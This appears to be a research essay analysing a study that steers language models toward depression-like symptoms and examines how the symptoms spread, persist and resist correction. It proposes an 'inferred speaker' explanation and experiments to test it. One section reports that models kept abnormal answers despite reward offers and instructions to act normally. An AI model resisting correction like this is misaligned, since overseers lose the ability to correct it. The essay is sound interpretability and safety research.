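An earlier version of the study used one model, Gemma-2-27B, with 14 symptoms. It steered for 50 steps, then ran 50 more without steering. When the steering stopped, the steered symptom weakened but often settled above zero, and the average activation of the other symptoms stayed roughly the same.

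The network theory predicts this result, but the two groups are weak evidence for the theory because Lee and colleagues chose pairs of opposite symptoms. A model that describes itself as worthless is unlikely to describe itself as uniquely important in the next sentence, whatever the mechanism.

Persistence also doesn't require different symptoms to sustain one another. The history for the depressed-mood question omits the previous answer to that question but includes answers to the nearly identical questions about affect and energy. Five answers about mood could sustain low mood without guilt or low self-esteem contributing. Researchers could check this by also removing answers on the same dimension from the history.

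### A causal graph with no hidden causes

Lee and colleagues then used the J-PCMCI+ algorithm to infer which symptoms influenced which. It tests whether one symptom's level at one step predicts another's at the next, after accounting for the rest. They fitted it to the 25 steered steps, using ten trials for each of the twelve symptoms. To remove unreliable links, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets and dropped any link that appeared in fewer than 70% of them.

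The graph found in the earlier version had many loops. Equations based on it predicted new activations with an average $R^2$ of 0.55, explaining about half the variance. A simulation using these equations reproduced the main pattern, including persistence after the steering stopped.

But the method assumes that no unmeasured variable drives several symptoms, and the network and latent-cause accounts disagree about whether one does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and hard to justify. Suppose the model forms an estimate of how gloomy the speaker is. That estimate could affect the twelve symptoms and also word choice and tone, which could influence the next step without appearing in the scores. The algorithm would then draw links between symptoms to account for this unmeasured influence.

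Even a correct link might be indirect. If guilt at one step makes the speaker seem gloomier, and that makes low self-esteem more likely at the next, the graph will show an arrow from guilt to low self-esteem. The fitted effects offer a partial check. If a single estimate of the speaker's gloominess carries all the influence within a group of symptoms, each symptom should affect the others in the same proportions, as in the spillover matrices described earlier.

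### Resistance to correction

The network theory also implies that a person with many active symptoms is harder to help than someone with one. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared histories from steps 25 and 50, in which several symptoms were active together, with histories in which they had steered all 30 answers toward a single symptom. Total activation was similar in both.

They then had the models answer again with one of three instructions added. One promised rewards for normal answers and punishment for abnormal ones, another ordered the model to respond normally, and the third told it to act like a normal AI agent. There were 360 samples with joint histories and 180 with single-symptom histories. Models resisted these corrections under joint activation.

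In the earlier version, activation partly resisted attempts to reduce it. When average activation exceeded 0.1, rewards, penalties, and instructions to forget the previous answers or to act normally all failed to bring it close to zero. Stronger activation before these attempts also predicted stronger activation afterward.

Three of the larger models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, wrote all the histories in the later experiment. The other nine read answers that those three had produced under steering, and never received the steering themselves. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it means that the nine models' resistance could come only from the text, which is the test proposed earlier for the text route.

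Comparing joint with single activation doesn't favor direct links either. Guilt, low self-esteem and pessimism together are better evidence of a depressed speaker than guilt repeated 30 times, so a model that infers what kind of speaker it is reading should also be harder to correct after a history containing all three.

Larger models reached a wider range of joint activation in the main task. Stronger couplings could explain this, but larger models may also be better at keeping 30 answers consistent with one character. Lee and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model and symptom, so differences in the initial push might contribute too.

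### Mimicry, persona and coherence

Lee and colleagues consider three simpler explanations for their results: pattern matching, persona modeling and semantic coherence. They argue that the behavior may be more than superficial mimicry. Adding a vector to a model's activations was enough to produce it, without prompting the model to act depressed or retraining it. They suggest that the links come from relations between thoughts that models learn from human text.

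Steering is a good answer to the simplest pattern-matching objection, that a model recites symptoms because a prompt has described a patient. But this answer applies only to the four steered answers. After those, the input contains descriptions of symptoms, and the model might continue that pattern as it would any other.

Semantic coherence is harder to separate from the network account. A model that has just written "I expect to fail" will tend not to write "I love a challenge" because the two conflict. If the first sentence changes the second, that is a causal influence, and the network theory allows links of any kind. But if coherence explains the result, the result is less specific to psychopathology. Researchers could test this by running the same task with 30 questions about a harmless subject, such as whether the speaker prefers the city or the countryside. If those answers spread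 and persisted equally well, the loop would be a general property of self-descriptions that a model rereads.

Persona modeling is the most serious alternative because it replaces the links with a single variable. The graph's structure may not count against it. In the earlier version, steering more central symptoms raised overall activation more, and symptoms closer together in the graph correlated more strongly. But some symptoms are better evidence of a depressed speaker than others, so they would have larger effects on everything else and tend to look central.

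Lee and colleagues also tested whether steering a symptom changed an agent's decisions in a counseling conversation and a game about sharing resources. They kept the steering on throughout, so these experiments don't show whether changes in behavior last after the steering stops.

### One gloomy speaker, inferred at every step

Once the steering stops, only the text carries over from one step to the next. The weights haven't changed, and the model computes new activations from the 29 answers in its input. Those answers could keep the symptoms going in at least two ways. Each symptom might directly make particular others more likely, or the model might infer from all the answers that the speaker is gloomy and then write what a gloomy speaker would say.

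A small example shows that the second mechanism is enough. Suppose a gloomy speaker gives gloomy answers to 80% of questions, and an ordinary speaker does so for 10%. Each answer depends only on the speaker. Before reading anything, the model assigns a 1% probability that the speaker is gloomy.

The warm-up leaves four gloomy answers in the history. Each multiplies the odds of a gloomy speaker by 8, so the odds become

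$$\frac{1}{99}\times 8^4 \approx 41,$$

a probability of 98%. The model then gives gloomy answers to about 20 of the other 26 questions. After the steering stops, it sees about 23 gloomy answers out of 29 and is almost certain that the speaker is gloomy, so the pattern continues. It would end only if the number of gloomy answers fell to about 13 or fewer, which would be very unlikely.

Spread and persistence both appear in this example, although no symptom has a direct link to another. The example also suggests that the warm-up matters a lot, because the probability of a gloomy speaker would have been close to zero if the four gloomy answers had appeared among 25 ordinary ones. Answers about the same symptom aren't really independent evidence, so a model should be less certain than this calculation implies, but the same kind of loop could still form.

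Within a single step, the model's estimate of the speaker is a common cause of all the answers. Across steps, the answers also change the next estimate, so the estimate acts as a hub connecting them. Lee and colleagues' results therefore count against a latent cause that the behaviors cannot affect, but they don't show whether the behaviors influence one another directly or only through this estimate.

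### Persistence in other experiments

Other work from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that much of the persistence comes from the text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested for a self-sustaining change within one forward pass by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 18 to 25. The earlier layers had not turned the push into a state that could continue without it.

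The effect of a brief push can last much longer over a whole answer. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of the prompt led a model to write "Sorry" and then refuse. Later tokens can attend to the steered token's activations as well as to the word "Sorry," so this example alone doesn't show which one sustained the refusal. Liu separated the two in *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) and found that a switch of output language persisted because of the text already written, while a switch between arithmetic operations mostly reverted.

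Memory files can have a similar effect across conversations. *Layered Mutability* (2026) gave an agent an edited description of itself, let it accumulate memories, then restored the original description. The agent's behavior did not return to normal while the memories remained.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) bears more directly on the inferred speaker. It studied models that described themselves in terms of distress during therapy-style questioning. Contradicting these self-descriptions did not significantly reduce their recurring themes, which changed by +0.13 per turn. Telling the model not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as factual memories reduced the themes by 0.67 per turn, even though the earlier answers were still in its context. This fits the speaker explanation, since the model had been told not to use those answers as evidence about itself. However, the contradiction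 also named several of the distressing themes, which might have revived them.

A self-description doesn't always sustain itself. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas assigned by a prompt faded toward the model's usual behavior as conversations grew longer. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), conversation history could maintain or destabilize a persona after researchers removed the system-level text that had anchored it. Lee and colleagues' task may favor persistence because every line of the history is a statement about the speaker, and no user changes the subject.

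Models can even recover while the push continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases, with remarks such as "wait, that's not right." Recent on-topic text did not fully explain the recovery, so some internal process may oppose the push.

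### Holding the speaker fixed

To distinguish direct links between behaviors from the effects of an inferred speaker, researchers could repeat Lee and colleagues' task while holding the model's estimate of the speaker fixed. They would first need to find a direction that represents that estimate. They could do this with Nadaf's method, which compares two descriptions of a text's author, here one depressed and one contented.

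If $v$ is the resulting direction, with length 1, and $c$ is the model's usual value along it when answering the same question without steering, the researchers would set

$$h' = h + (c - v\cdot h)\,v$$

at several layers for every token. The 29 earlier answers would stay in the input, so the text loop could continue. Only the activity along the speaker direction would be fixed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Lee and colleagues' study. They found a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters and kept activations from falling below a chosen value along it. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without reducing performance on their capability tests. Their direction might not work here, because a gloomy Assistant could still be recognizably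 the Assistant.

The researchers could hold the speaker direction fixed from the start in some runs and only after step 25 in others. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Held from the start: answers to the other 26 questions | Held after step 25: answers once steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| One inferred speaker | Stay ordinary | All symptoms fade, even though the old answers are still in view |
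| Direct links between symptoms | Still show related symptoms | Symptoms continue to sustain one another |
| Separate causes | Stay ordinary, as they would without the hold | The steered symptom may persist through similar questions, but does not sustain others |

If both mechanisms contribute, the hold should reduce the spread but not end it. The researchers could also release the hold after a few steps. If the speaker estimate had been sustaining the loop, the answers produced during the hold would be ordinary, and the symptoms should not return.

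Holding the direction fixed might instead stop the model from expressing gloom at all, which would look like evidence for the inferred speaker. The researchers could check this by steering each symptom directly during the hold and seeing whether the model can still express it. They should also hold a random direction fixed for comparison, preferably one along which activations vary by a similar amount.

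If the spread continued under the hold, the result would be harder to interpret, because the chosen direction might not capture the speaker estimate. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a direction that continuously tracks a character's emotional state and found no convincing one. The emotion directions they found mostly reflected what was relevant to the current text. They suggest that the model may use attention to recover a character's state from earlier tokens when needed.

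Lu and colleagues found something similar for the Assistant. The latest user message predicted a response's position along their axis well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted how far the position had moved since the previous response ($R^2$ of 0.10). Both findings are consistent with the model repeatedly inferring the speaker from the text, but that speaker may have no single direction that an intervention could hold fixed.

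Researchers could therefore also attribute the same 29 answers to another person, Anna, and ask the model the remaining question about itself. If its answers became ordinary, the loop would depend on the model treating the gloomy statements as its own. If the symptoms still spread, the words would be prompting related ones no matter who said them. This test alone couldn't rule out direct links, because a model might apply them only to statements about the same person. But combined with the hold, it would help show whether any remaining spread came from an estimate of the speaker that the hold missed or from the content of the answers.
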